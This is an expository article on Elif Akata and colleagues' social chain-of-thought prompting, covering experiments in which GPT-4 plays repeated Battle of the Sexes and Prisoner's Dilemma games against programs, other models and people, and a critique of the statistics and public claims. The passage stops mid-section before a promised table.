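# Elif Akata's social chain-of-thought prompting and its effect on how language models play repeated games

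## The two games and the idea of predicting the other player first

Social chain-of-thought (SCoT) is a method of prompting a large language model to predict another player's next move in a game, then choose its own move given that prediction. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Elif Akata, a researcher at Helmholtz Munich in Germany, and five co-authors described the method in a 2023 preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, but did not name it until the version that the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025.

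In the games Akata and colleagues used, two players choose at the same time between two options, and the same pair plays ten rounds. Both know the payoffs and the number of rounds in advance. A language model receives the rules and the results of earlier rounds as text and answers J or F. Akata and colleagues chose these neutral labels so that familiar names for the options would not influence its choice. Most of the evidence on SCoT comes from two such games, and a correct prediction of the other player's move helps much more in one than in the other.

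### The Battle of the Sexes

In the traditional story behind this game, a couple is planning an evening. One would rather watch football and the other would rather go to the ballet, but neither enjoys going alone. In each cell below, player 1's points come first.

| | Player 2 picks football | Player 2 picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

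A player's best response is the move that earns the most given what the other player does. In this game, that is always the same choice as the other player's. If player 2 chooses ballet, player 1 gets 7 points for choosing ballet and none for choosing football.

If player 1 can predict player 2's move, both players can score more. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will pick football with probability *p*. Football then earns player 1 an average of 10*p* points and ballet earns 7(1 − *p*), so football is the better choice whenever *p* is above 7/17, or about 0.41. A player 1 who thinks both moves are equally likely (*p* = 0.5) should therefore pick football every time, for an average of 5 points a round. If player 1 could predict each move correctly and copy it, the average would rise to 8.5. Player 2 would gain even more, going from an average of 3.5 points a round against someone who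 always picks football to 8.5 against someone who copies.

People who can't predict each other's choices often fail to match. In the equilibrium where both players randomize, each picks their own preferred option with probability 10/17, and they match in only about 48% of rounds. People behave similarly in single rounds. *Normative conflict and history dependence* cites earlier laboratory studies with mismatch rates as high as 60%.

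When the game is repeated, players can take turns getting their preferred outcome. Over ten rounds, five evenings of football and five of ballet bring each player 85 points. Their total of 170 is the most the pair can earn, since every match is worth 17 points between them. Football every time would produce the same total but split it 100 to 70, so turn-taking is easier for both sides to accept. Neither player has to promise to keep taking turns, because a player who breaks the pattern gets nothing in that round. Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, separate the benefit of turn-taking into a smaller conflict of interest and better coordination. According to *Normative conflict and history dependence*, laboratory players have consistently used turn-taking to resolve the conflict.

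Akata and colleagues wrote a program that switches options every round, to simulate people who take turns. GPT-4, the OpenAI model they mainly studied, did not adapt to this pattern when they asked only for its move. This failure led them to the idea of social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player either cooperates or defects, meaning that the player betrays the other for private gain.

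| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Defecting earns 10 points instead of 8 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 0 against a defector. Since defection is the best response to both moves, correctly predicting the other player's move in a single round wouldn't change the choice of a player who cares only about points. Yet two players who follow this reasoning get 5 points each, when they would have got 8 each by cooperating.

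Defecting is still the rational choice over ten rounds if both players know which round is last, even though a player can punish a defection in a later round. Nobody can punish anything after round ten, so both players should defect there. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate then to build goodwill, and they should defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Perfectly rational players who trust each other's rationality therefore end with 50 points each, instead of the 80 they would get by always cooperating. Akata and colleagues point out that the argument fails if the game never ends or if the players do not know when it will end, in which case partly cooperative strategies can be worthwhile.

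The argument also depends on a strong assumption about the partner. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, defecting from the start earns 10 points once and 5 points nine times, 55 in all, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 82. To do well here, a player has to predict how the partner will react to its own moves over many rounds, but SCoT prompts only for a prediction of the partner's next move. A player who chooses the best response to that prediction will defect, so the payoffs alone give little reason to expect SCoT to produce joint cooperation. Any such effect would have to come from something else, such as a willingness to cooperate with someone who looks likely to do the same.

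### Chain-of-thought prompting and theory of mind

SCoT takes its name from chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight sample problems before the real question, each with a solution written in ordinary sentences, and the model imitated the format. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. Only very large models improved, and there was little or no gain on single-step problems.

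Wei and colleagues also tested two other explanations for why the method helps. A longer answer might simply give the model more computation, so they had it write a row of dots before answering. The examples might only help the model recall relevant knowledge, so they moved the reasoning to after the answer. Neither version helped. With LaMDA, another Google model, accuracy on the same problems was 6.5% without the method and 14.3% with it, but 6.4% with dots and 6.1% with the reasoning placed last. So what the model writes matters, and it has to come before the answer.

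Researchers soon tried the technique on questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or will do. A typical question involves a false belief. For example, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and goes out, and her sister later puts them under the bed. The model is asked where Sarah will assume they are. Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, put 16 scenarios of this kind to four OpenAI models, 20 times each. GPT-4 answered nearly 80% correctly with no help, and 100% when given two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, rose by 41 percentage points to 91%. People scored 87%.

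Akata and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect that a thinking step would help in games. The result is suggestive, but it comes from only 16 scenarios. Moghaddam and Honey also found that worked examples unrelated to minds, such as ones about the contents of a photograph, raised GPT-4's accuracy on the four scenarios it had mostly failed. If that holds beyond four scenarios, part of the benefit came from reasoning in steps rather than from thinking about another person.

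A second group of prompts makes social reasoning explicit. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, named after the theory that people understand others by simulating them. The first of its two prompts gives the model a story and asks which events a given character knows about. The second contains only those events and asks a question about the character, so facts the character never learned can't mislead the model. The paper came out six months after Akata's preprint, so it is a parallel development and not a source of SCoT.

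On the false-belief questions of ToMI, a standard test set of such stories, GPT-4 scored 25.5% when it answered directly, 74.25% with chain-of-thought prompting and 87.75% with SimToM. On BigTOM, a set with more natural stories, it scored 89% when it answered directly, and SimToM (92%) did no better than chain-of-thought prompting (93.25%). Wilf and colleagues caution that GPT-4 generated the BigTOM stories.

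Wilf and colleagues' follow-up tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo are more directly relevant to SCoT because they changed the two-step structure. With SimToM, this model answered 81% of the ToMI false-belief questions correctly. When they merged both steps into one prompt, accuracy fell to 58.75%. When they kept two prompts but replaced the question about the character's knowledge with a general request to reason step by step, it fell to 31.75%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. So for this model, the extra step had to ask about the other person. This seems to conflict with Moghaddam and Honey's success with non-social examples, though they supplied worked solutions and used different questions and models.

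### Training people to consider other minds

SCoT also draws on psychology. Akata and colleagues argue that people reason better about others when prompted to, and they mention computer-aided simulations that ask autistic children to imagine different actions and their outcomes. For this, they cite a randomized trial, *Theory of Mind Training in Children with Autism* by Begeer, Gevers and colleagues (2010).

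In that trial, therapists taught groups of five or six children in 16 weekly sessions, without computer aid. The sessions began with listening and recognizing emotions, moved on to false beliefs and deception, and ended with questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Begeer and colleagues enrolled 40 autistic children aged 8 to 13 with IQs in the normal range, and randomly assigned half to the training and half to a waiting list. They had results for 36 children at the end.

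The trained children improved at reasoning about beliefs. On the 38-point part of a theory-of-mind interview that covers beliefs and false beliefs, they gained 4.74 points, compared with 1.64 for children on the waiting list, a large effect (*d* = 1.00). But the trained children started about 2.5 points lower and the two groups finished almost level, so some of the gain may be catching up. Begeer and colleagues also worry about "teaching to the test", because the therapists had used the interview's belief material in the sessions.

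The training did not change children's everyday social behaviour, as reported by parents in a questionnaire. Problem scores fell slightly in both groups, by 1.87 points with training and 2.94 without it (*p* = 0.84). The children's own reports of empathy did not change either. Begeer and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire was too broad to detect small changes. With only 36 children, the trial could also easily have missed a modest effect.

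Later studies are more favourable. Holopainen, de Veld and colleagues (2018), in *Does Theory of Mind Training Enhance Empathy in Autism?*, rated 135 children's responses in structured observations instead of relying on questionnaires. Trained children became more responsive to others' feelings than those on the waiting list. *The Effectiveness of Theory of Mind Training On the Social Skills of Children with High Functioning Autism Spectrum Disorders* also reports higher ratings of social skills after training. The evidence is mixed overall, and the trial that Akata and colleagues cite is weak support for their analogy. SCoT is supposed to change behaviour, but the training in that trial improved answers to questions about other minds without visibly changing behaviour.

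The children had to apply what they learned in a therapist's room to the rest of their lives. SCoT instead asks the model for a prediction immediately before every move, so the prediction is in its context when it chooses.

### How SCoT differs from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting lets the model choose what to write in its intermediate steps. In a game, the model might write about its own payoffs, fairness or the rules, and never consider what the other player is about to do. In SCoT, the intermediate step is a prediction of the other player's next move.

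The method also doesn't require any written reasoning. Akata and colleagues asked their models to indicate an option with a single token, which is a word or piece of a word, so the prediction can be as short as the letter J. For the prediction, they asked GPT-4 only which option the other player would choose, though in places they describe the method more loosely, as having the model imagine possible actions and outcomes before it decides.

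SimToM is closer in structure, since it also fixes what the first step is about. In a false-belief story, a character lacks information that the model has, and SimToM works by hiding that information from the model. In Akata's games, however, both players see the same rules and history, so there is nothing to hide, and the only unknown is the other player's next move. Once the model has written down its prediction in the Battle of the Sexes, it only has to repeat the same letter.

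## GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes against programs and other models

Akata and colleagues first ran five language models through 144 games with two players and two options each. GPT-4 scored highest overall. In games where one outcome is best for both players, it earned 99% of the points it could have earned under ideal play by both sides, compared with 87% in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 80% in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. The measure penalizes sharing, since even perfect turn-taking in the Battle of the Sexes earns only 85 of a possible 100 points. But when the researchers looked at GPT-4's individual moves in that game, they found a failure that the scoring measure doesn't explain.

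### How the games worked

GPT-4 played against itself and four other models: OpenAI's older text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. It also played against three simple programs. One always chose football, one always chose ballet, and one alternated between the two.

In each round, the model received a new prompt with one sentence on the payoffs for each outcome, both players' choices and points from every earlier round, and a question about which option it chose. J stood for football and F for ballet, but the prompts used only the letters. Each prompt described the game from the recipient's side, so "you" meant player 1 in one prompt and player 2 in the other. The models had no other memory, so their only information about a partner came from the prompt.

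The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to 0. At that setting a model gives its most probable answer, so the same prompt should produce the same move every time. They also limited each answer to one token, which left no room for written reasoning.

### Predicting the pattern without following it

The alternating partner opened with the other player's favourite and then switched every round. As player 1, base GPT-4 (asked only for its move) chose football in all ten rounds, so the two players matched in only five.

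Akata and colleagues tested whether the prompt caused GPT-4's failure to alternate. They changed the order and the letters of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and presented the game as a cooking competition and as a collaborative project. GPT-4 still did not alternate. When they gradually changed the payoffs until ballet became GPT-4's preferred option, it switched from always choosing football to always choosing ballet.

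Base GPT-4 did respond to some partners. Against the program that always chose ballet, it chose ballet too in six of the ten rounds. Always choosing football is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to pick either option, so base GPT-4's play would make sense for someone who had counted the partner's choices but missed their order.

Two further tests showed that GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternating pattern, even though it ignored the pattern when choosing its own moves. In the first, the researchers asked GPT-4 as it played, "Which option do you predict the other player will choose?" Its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. In the second, they presented the history of GPT-4's game with the alternating partner as a game between two other players and asked what player 2 would do next. These predictions were correct from round 3. Each result comes from only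 one game, so the two-round difference could be chance.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, cites a similar finding by Yamin and colleagues that models' decisions did not consistently fit the probabilities they had stated. A model that can answer a question about its partner may not use that answer when it needs it for a different question.

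### The SCoT procedure

With SCoT, each round has three steps:

1. The model reads the rules and the history, and predicts which option the other player will choose.
2. A second question repeats that prediction and asks the model for its own move.
3. Both players' moves go into the history, and the next round starts with a new prediction.

Kang later rebuilt the method for a game with the same payoffs and published the prompts, whose wording may differ from the original. The second prompt starts with the model's prediction ("Given that you think the other player will choose...") and tells the model to "imagine the outcome for both of your possible actions". The model must then compare the two outcomes and answer with a single letter.

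The request to imagine outcomes reflects Akata and colleagues' looser description of SCoT. It directs the model to the consequences of its own choice, while the prediction directs it to its partner, and either could affect the result. But the model answers with one letter and never writes down its comparison of outcomes, so the predicted letter is the only new information in its context. The written prediction is the likelier cause, because in experiments by Wei and colleagues, reasoning helped only when the model wrote it out before answering.

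### The game round by round

With SCoT, GPT-4 matched the alternating partner in 80% of rounds and chose football in 70%. Akata and colleagues also report that GPT-4 alternated from round 5 on. Only one sequence of moves fits all three facts, and the table shows it with GPT-4's points in brackets.

| Round | Alternating partner | Base GPT-4 | GPT-4 with SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Football | Football (10) | Football (10) |
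| 2 | Ballet | Football (0) | Football (0) |
| 3 | Football | Football (10) | Football (10) |
| 4 | Ballet | Football (0) | Football (0) |
| 5 | Football | Football (10) | Football (10) |
| 6 | Ballet | Football (0) | Ballet (7) |
| 7 | Football | Football (10) | Football (10) |
| 8 | Ballet | Football (0) | Ballet (7) |
| 9 | Football | Football (10) | Football (10) |
| 10 | Ballet | Football (0) | Ballet (7) |
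| **Total** | | **50** | **71** |

With SCoT, the partner's score rose from 35 points to 65. The partner gained more than GPT-4 because all three extra matches were on ballet, the partner's favourite. Perfect turn-taking would have given each player 85 points, so SCoT removed 60% of each player's shortfall.

GPT-4's moves matched the partner's from round 5, the same round in which its predictions became reliable in the first prediction test. This suggests that it failed to match the partner in rounds 2 and 4 because it predicted wrongly, and that it acted on its predictions once they were right. If SCoT used the observer's version of the question and GPT-4 again predicted correctly from round 3, it would fail to match only in round 2, and the scores would be 78 for GPT-4 and 75 for the partner.

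### Other partners and the other seat

The researchers tested every pairing of players in both seats, and the results varied by pairing. As player 1, GPT-4 with SCoT matched each of its nine partners at least as often as base GPT-4 did, averaging 91% of rounds compared with 73%. The largest gain came against text-davinci-003, where the rate rose from 40% to 80%.

GPT-4's average rose much more when it was player 2, from 43% to 90%. Most partners playing as player 1 chose football nearly every time, while base GPT-4 tended to hold out for ballet. Against the program that always chose football, base GPT-4 always chose ballet, and neither side scored. With SCoT, it chose football in all ten rounds, earning 70 points to the program's 100. Choosing football was the best response because the program never changed its choice.

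When GPT-4 was player 2 against the alternating partner, SCoT made coordination worse. The match rate fell from 50% to 30%, and at 17 points per match, the pair's joint score fell from 85 to 51. When GPT-4 was player 1, SCoT raised the joint score from 85 to 136. The paper's main text discusses only the player 1 game, but its finding that SCoT teaches GPT-4 to alternate depends on which player GPT-4 is.

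The other results suggest a possible reason. As player 2 with SCoT, GPT-4 matched the always-football program in every round and missed the always-ballet program once, so it seems to have opened with football. The alternating partner, now player 1, opened with ballet, so the first round was a mismatch. If GPT-4 had then predicted that its partner would repeat its last move, it would have been right about the two programs that never switched and wrong about the alternating partner every time. It did somewhat better than that against the alternating partner, with three matches. This explanation is only a guess, because the published match rates don't include GPT-4's predictions.

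### Coordination and fairness

The four pairings of GPT-4 with itself show which player benefits. Akata and colleagues report how often the players matched and how often player 1 chose football. The points below are calculated from those rates, assuming that base GPT-4 always chose ballet as player 2, which is consistent with the reported rates.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds matched | Player 1's points | Player 2's points |
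|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-4 | Base GPT-4 | 6 | 42 | 60 |
| Base GPT-4 | SCoT | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| SCoT | Base GPT-4 | 9 | 63 | 90 |
| SCoT | SCoT | 10 | 100 | 70 |

SCoT raises the joint score in every case, from 102 points with two base players to as much as 170. But when only one player uses it, the other earns more. Base GPT-4 as player 1 earns 100 points because its SCoT partner follows it to football in every round. When the SCoT player is player 1, it fails to coordinate with its partner in the first round and then accepts ballet in the other nine.

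A player can therefore gain by insisting on its preferred option against an opponent that uses SCoT. If player 1 uses SCoT, player 2 earns 90 points as base GPT-4 and only 70 with SCoT. Player 1 still benefits from using SCoT against base GPT-4, earning 63 points with it and 42 without it, because going along with the other player's preferred option earns more than failing to coordinate.

When two SCoT players met, both chose football in all ten rounds, which gave them the highest possible joint score but split it unequally. Once both have chosen football, each has reason to predict it again, and each new match strengthens that prediction. Neither prompt includes a question about whose turn it is. GPT-4 alternated in the earlier example because its partner did, and these games don't show two SCoT players starting to take turns on their own.

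Player 2's opening choice of football may not have been a concession, either. Football was option J, which came first in the prompts. Akata and colleagues had excluded several smaller models because they chose the first option more than 95% of the time, and two of the remaining models, Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-002, chose football as either player. Base GPT-4 did not show this bias, but its prediction of the other player's first move might have, since it had no history to learn from. The researchers describe checks on option order for base GPT-4, which don't rule this out.

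### Limits of the design

The match rates in these games are all multiples of 10%, as they would be if each pairing played a single ten-round game. One game would be enough if GPT-4 always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but the results suggest that it did not. As player 2, base GPT-4 faced four partners that chose football in every round: the always-football program, Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It should have received the same prompts against all four until its own moves differed. Yet it matched the first two in none of the ten rounds, text-davinci-002 in one and text-davinci-003 in six. Its answers may have varied even at temperature 0, or OpenAI may have changed the model between runs. Either way, a difference of a few rounds between two pairings could be noise, including the fall from five matches to three in the player 2 role and the rise from five to eight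 in the main example. The rise has better support, because it begins when GPT-4's predictions become correct and base GPT-4 never alternated in any of the prompt variations.

Of the five models, the researchers tried SCoT only on GPT-4, so these games can't show whether SCoT works only with models that already predict the other player's moves well. The programs also never reacted to GPT-4's choices. A person who takes turns might give up after two missed rounds or refuse to let the other player have football every time.

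A more basic problem is that Akata and colleagues compared SCoT only with asking for a move directly, not with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, as other groups later did, or with an irrelevant extra question. If asking GPT-4 to name the partner's move in round 1 had helped just as much, the benefit would have come from the extra step or from drawing attention to the history. Only a larger gain from SCoT would show that predicting the partner's next move matters.

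A further control would be to replace GPT-4's prediction with a random letter. GPT-4 might repeat whichever letter appears just before the question, without working out what it would earn. In the Battle of the Sexes, repeating the predicted letter and choosing the best response produce the same move, so even perfect coordination wouldn't show which one GPT-4 is doing. They differ in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who expects cooperation earns more by defecting, but the researchers did not include a SCoT player in their Prisoner's Dilemma games between programs and models.

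## GPT-4 against 195 people in both games

The programs in the earlier games followed fixed rules whatever GPT-4 did, but people can give in, retaliate or lose patience. Akata and colleagues therefore had 195 people play against GPT-4, with and without SCoT, in the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper's main text reports no other Prisoner's Dilemma games with a SCoT player.

### How the experiment worked

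The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants were fluent in English and about 27 years old on average. They had to answer questions about the rules correctly before playing. Each earned £3 plus a bonus of one cent per point, up to £2.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to base GPT-4 or SCoT GPT-4 for the whole experiment. Everyone played ten rounds of each game, and the researchers varied which game came first so that practice would not favour either game. GPT-4 had no memory of the first game during the second.

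All participants played both games against GPT-4, though they expected a different opponent in each. They knew that an opponent could be a person or an artificial agent, and after each game they guessed which kind they had faced.

Participants had 20 seconds to make each choice, and the researchers excluded 21 people who ran out of time. It appears that the 195 participants do not include those 21, because the score comparisons have 193 degrees of freedom, two fewer than 195.

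### More matches in the Battle of the Sexes

Participants scored higher against SCoT GPT-4 than against base GPT-4 (β = 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15). Here β is the estimated difference between the two groups, and the interval is the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well.

The unit of that difference is unclear. The methods section describes regression estimates as standardized, which would make the difference 0.74 standard deviations. But dividing β by its *t* value of 3.49 gives a standard error of 0.21, while a standardized difference between two groups of about 98 people would have a standard error near 0.14, so the unit is more likely points per round. If so, participants earned about 7 points more over ten rounds when GPT-4 used SCoT, or roughly half a standard deviation.

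Successful coordination also rose (β = 0.33, interval 0.15 to 0.51). This coefficient is probably in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether the players match, which would mean that SCoT raised the odds of a match by 39%. The main text shows the group averages only in a bar chart, but if people matched base GPT-4 in half of the rounds, they would have matched SCoT GPT-4 in about 58%, a little less than one extra match per game.

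The two results are consistent. A participant earns 7 or 10 points from a match, so 8 extra matches in 100 rounds would add about 0.7 points per round, close to the estimated 0.74. They would add about 1.4 points per round to the pair's joint score, leaving roughly 0.65 for GPT-4. People and GPT-4 seem to have shared the gain about equally, although both estimates are uncertain and the main text doesn't report GPT-4's own scores.

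SCoT helped much less here than it did against the alternating partner, where it added three matches in ten rounds. One likely reason is that people adapt. Someone who notices that base GPT-4 keeps choosing its own favourite can go along with it and earn 7 points a round, while the alternating partner matched it only every second round. If people did this, base GPT-4 already coordinated fairly well with them, so SCoT had less to improve.

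### Base GPT-4's grudges in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Before the experiment with people, Akata and colleagues had base GPT-4 play the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself, four other models and three programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected, and the third defected in round 1 and then always cooperated.

Base GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and kept cooperating as long as its partner did. Against itself and against the program that always cooperated, it earned 80 points by cooperating in all ten rounds, including the last, when its partner could no longer punish it for defecting.

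After a single defection, however, GPT-4 never cooperated again. To check whether the wording caused this, the researchers made the same kinds of changes as in the Battle of the Sexes, and they also tried longer games. When they varied the labels and currency, GPT-4 and the program that defected once both cooperated in at most 10% of rounds, except in two variations that counted winnings in coins.

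Two other prompts help explain why GPT-4 kept defecting after the other player defected once. In one, the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, so its behavior was not simply due to a failure to understand that the other player would cooperate again.

In another test, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes. They took this idea from an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in which people forgave more readily when they knew a defection might be an accident. GPT-4 started cooperating again, in round 3 according to the 2023 preprint.

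The table shows how much forgiveness lowers the payoff. It gives the totals against the program that defects once, assuming that GPT-4, when given the prompt about mistakes, defected only in round 2.

| GPT-4's moves | GPT-4's points | Program's points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in round 1, then always defects (base GPT-4) | 90 | 10 |
| Always defects (told about the single defection) | 95 | 5 |
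| Defects only in round 2 (told about mistakes) | 74 | 74 |
| Always cooperates | 72 | 82 |

GPT-4 earns more by continuing to defect than by forgiving, because this program never retaliates. If GPT-4 forgives from round 3, it scores 16 fewer points and the program scores 64 more. The prompt about mistakes makes the program's past defection look less hostile. SCoT doesn't do this, since it only has GPT-4 predict the partner's next move, so its effect on cooperation needs a separate explanation.

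### Slightly more cooperation with people

With SCoT, joint cooperation between GPT-4 and the participants rose slightly (β = 0.24, interval 0.05 to 0.42). If that estimate is in log-odds, it amounts to at most 6 extra rounds of joint cooperation in every 100. Participants' scores did not change detectably (β = 0.10, interval −0.31 to 0.51).

Both results can be true because joint cooperation in a round can help or hurt the participant, depending on what would have happened otherwise.

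| What joint cooperation replaces | Change for participant | Change for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | +3 | +3 |
| Only the participant defects | −2 | +8 |
| Only GPT-4 defects | +8 | −2 |

If three of the extra rounds replaced the participant's lone defection and two replaced joint defection, the participant would gain nothing. Even if all 6 had replaced joint defection, participants would have earned only 0.18 points more per round, a difference well inside the interval. The experiment was too small to detect one that small, and the researchers did not choose the sample size by statistical calculation.

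Akata and colleagues conclude that SCoT can increase cooperation in this game "without changing scores", but that can't be true of both players. Joint cooperation gives the pair 16 points in total and every other outcome gives them 10, so more joint cooperation always raises their combined score. Six more rounds of joint cooperation in every 100 would add an average of 0.36 points per round. If participants gained 0.10 of that, as estimated, GPT-4 gained the other 0.26. The uncertainty is large, but the model may have benefited more than the people did.

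The rise in cooperation is uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.094, close to the minimum of 0.09 that 1,950 independent rounds would give. But rounds of this game depend on each other, particularly when one defection can end cooperation for good. If the regression ignored this, the true interval is wider and may include zero. The researchers also report a Bayes factor of 6.5, which is moderate evidence for an effect. It means the data were 6.5 times as likely if SCoT made a difference as if it made none.

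Defecting is always the best response in this game, so if the effect is real, GPT-4 was not simply choosing the best response to its predictions. It may have cooperated when it expected cooperation, or repeated the letter it had just predicted, and both habits produce the same moves here. The main text doesn't separate participants' choices from GPT-4's, so the rise could also have come partly from participants cooperating more. Running SCoT GPT-4 against the program that defects once would have helped isolate GPT-4's part in the rise, because that program's later moves don't depend on GPT-4's.

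### How people respond to being asked for a prediction

Economists have long asked participants to predict other players' moves, and some worried that asking would change how people play. Croson (2000), in *Thinking like a game theorist*, tested this in two experiments. People who had to state what they expected of others played closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium, which in these games meant cooperating less. A plausible explanation is that thinking about the other player's choice makes people notice that defecting earns them more whatever the other player does. GPT-4's small change with SCoT was in the opposite direction.

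Base GPT-4 resembles people more closely in failing to act on what it could predict. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games once each, with three options per player, and state what they expected their opponents to do. On average, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when predicting than when playing. Similarly, base GPT-4 could predict the alternating partner's moves but kept choosing football.

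People tend to act on their beliefs more often in games with only two options, so the comparison may overstate how common this failure would be in Akata's games. In a 2004 version of their paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker report that asking people for their beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on their later actions. By contrast, asking GPT-4 for a prediction changed its play in the Battle of the Sexes, possibly because SCoT repeats the prediction when it asks for GPT-4's own move, which makes the prediction harder to ignore.

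Taking another person's perspective can also make people more selfish. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, asked members of groups to consider how the others saw a conflict over shared resources. These participants judged a smaller share to be fair for themselves, but then took more. The researchers argue that, in a competition, thinking about others leads people to expect selfish behaviour and respond by acting selfishly themselves.

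If GPT-4 followed that pattern, SCoT would make it expect more defection and defect more in return. The slight rise in joint cooperation doesn't suggest that this happened. But SCoT requires much less than Epley and colleagues did, since GPT-4 doesn't have to work out what the other player thinks or sees as fair. After several rounds of cooperation, it could predict another just by extrapolating from them.

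### Did participants think they were playing a person?

Participants were more likely to think that SCoT GPT-4 was human than that base GPT-4 was (β = 0.54). The printed confidence interval, 0.05 to 0.42, does not contain this estimate and is identical to the interval for joint cooperation, so it is probably a copying error. The estimate and its *z* value of 8.31 imply an interval of about 0.41 to 0.67.

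Even that interval looks too narrow. The participants made 390 guesses, one after each game, and a log-odds comparison of 390 guesses can't have a standard error below about 0.20. The reported figures imply 0.065, which is almost exactly what 3,900 guesses would give. This suggests the analysis counted each guess ten times, once per round. Counting each guess once would widen the interval to roughly 0.14 to 0.94, and further if a person's two guesses tended to agree.

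On those figures, SCoT still made GPT-4 seem more human, but the size of the effect is much less certain. For example, if people guessed "human" 40% of the time for base GPT-4, the estimate implies they would do so about 53% of the time for SCoT GPT-4.

The guesses don't show why SCoT GPT-4 seemed more human. Participants may have taken its willingness to go along with them as a human trait. The guess is less likely to have caused the cooperation, because participants made it after the last round, but they may have formed an impression earlier that could have affected how they played. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found that people cooperated with AI at high rates in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but did not develop the trust that people develop with each other. They attribute this cooperation to conditional rules rather than a social bond.

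### The researchers' public statements

In Helmholtz Munich's press release *AI Meets Game Theory*, Akata says that participants "often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI". The experiment supports the weaker claim that people mistook SCoT GPT-4 for a human more often than they mistook base GPT-4 for one. Nobody in the experiment played against a real person, so it can't show how often participants would have recognized one. A "human" guess could therefore reflect a general tendency to assume that opponents are people.

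Akata also describes the prompted model as "acting in ways that felt much more human". The guesses and the better coordination in the Battle of the Sexes fit this description. But human players of that game often take turns, and the main text doesn't report whether SCoT GPT-4 and its human partners did.

Eric Schulz, a co-author of the paper and head of the institute where Akata works, describes the AI as sometimes "almost too rational for its own good", pointing to its quick retaliation and its trouble with trust and compromise. GPT-4 did retaliate quickly, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma this earned it more points against the program that defected once. It was also less rational in the game-theoretic sense than Schulz suggests, since it cooperated to the end with a partner that never defected, earning 80 points when always defecting would have earned 100. His description doesn't fit the Battle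 of the Sexes either, because a more rational player would have followed the alternating partner's pattern.

Helmholtz Munich also credits SCoT with making the AI more cooperative and better at reaching "mutually beneficial outcomes" with people. This fits the results in the Battle of the Sexes, where participants gained about 7 points per game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation increased only slightly and participants did not detectably benefit. Akata suggests that this research could lead to AI that helps patients keep taking their medication or supports people with anxiety. The experiment offers little evidence about either use, because participants exchanged no messages with GPT-4 and had only a few pence at stake in each round.

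## Tests by other groups with newer models and other games

Other researchers have since tried SCoT on seven models besides GPT-4, and one group also compared it with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Some models improved a lot, some improved little or not at all, and one played much worse.

### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models measure the wrong ability. They use "literal theory of mind" to mean predicting what others will do, and "functional theory of mind" to mean responding well to it. Tests for people can measure prediction alone because a person who can predict someone's next move will normally use that knowledge, but language models often don't.

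Riemer and colleagues found that a model can predict its partner's moves and still play badly. They tested Llama-2 70B, an older Meta model, in rock-paper-scissors against partners that made the same choice in all 100 rounds. The model correctly predicted 96.8% of its partners' moves but scored 0.97 points per round less than perfect play would have, about the same as a player choosing at random.

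This loss is called regret, and it is their measure of functional theory of mind. Over *T* rounds, regret per round is

(1/*T*) Σ (*r\*ₜ* − *rₜ*)

where *rₜ* is what the player earned in round *t* and *r\*ₜ* is what the best possible play against the same partner would have earned.

They used the same payoffs as Akata and colleagues for the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma, again with 100 rounds and partners that never changed their move. These partners should be easier to play against than the alternating partner that SCoT helped GPT-4 to match, because the model only has to notice one constant choice.

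### SCoT and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting compared

Riemer and colleagues tested SCoT with two ways of getting the model's prediction of the other player's choice. In one, they asked the model a question about that choice. In the other, they gave it an unfinished sentence about the choice and took the option it rated more likely to come next.

The table shows the results for Llama-3 70B in the Battle of the Sexes. The third column gives the regret the model would have had if it had always chosen the best response to its prediction.

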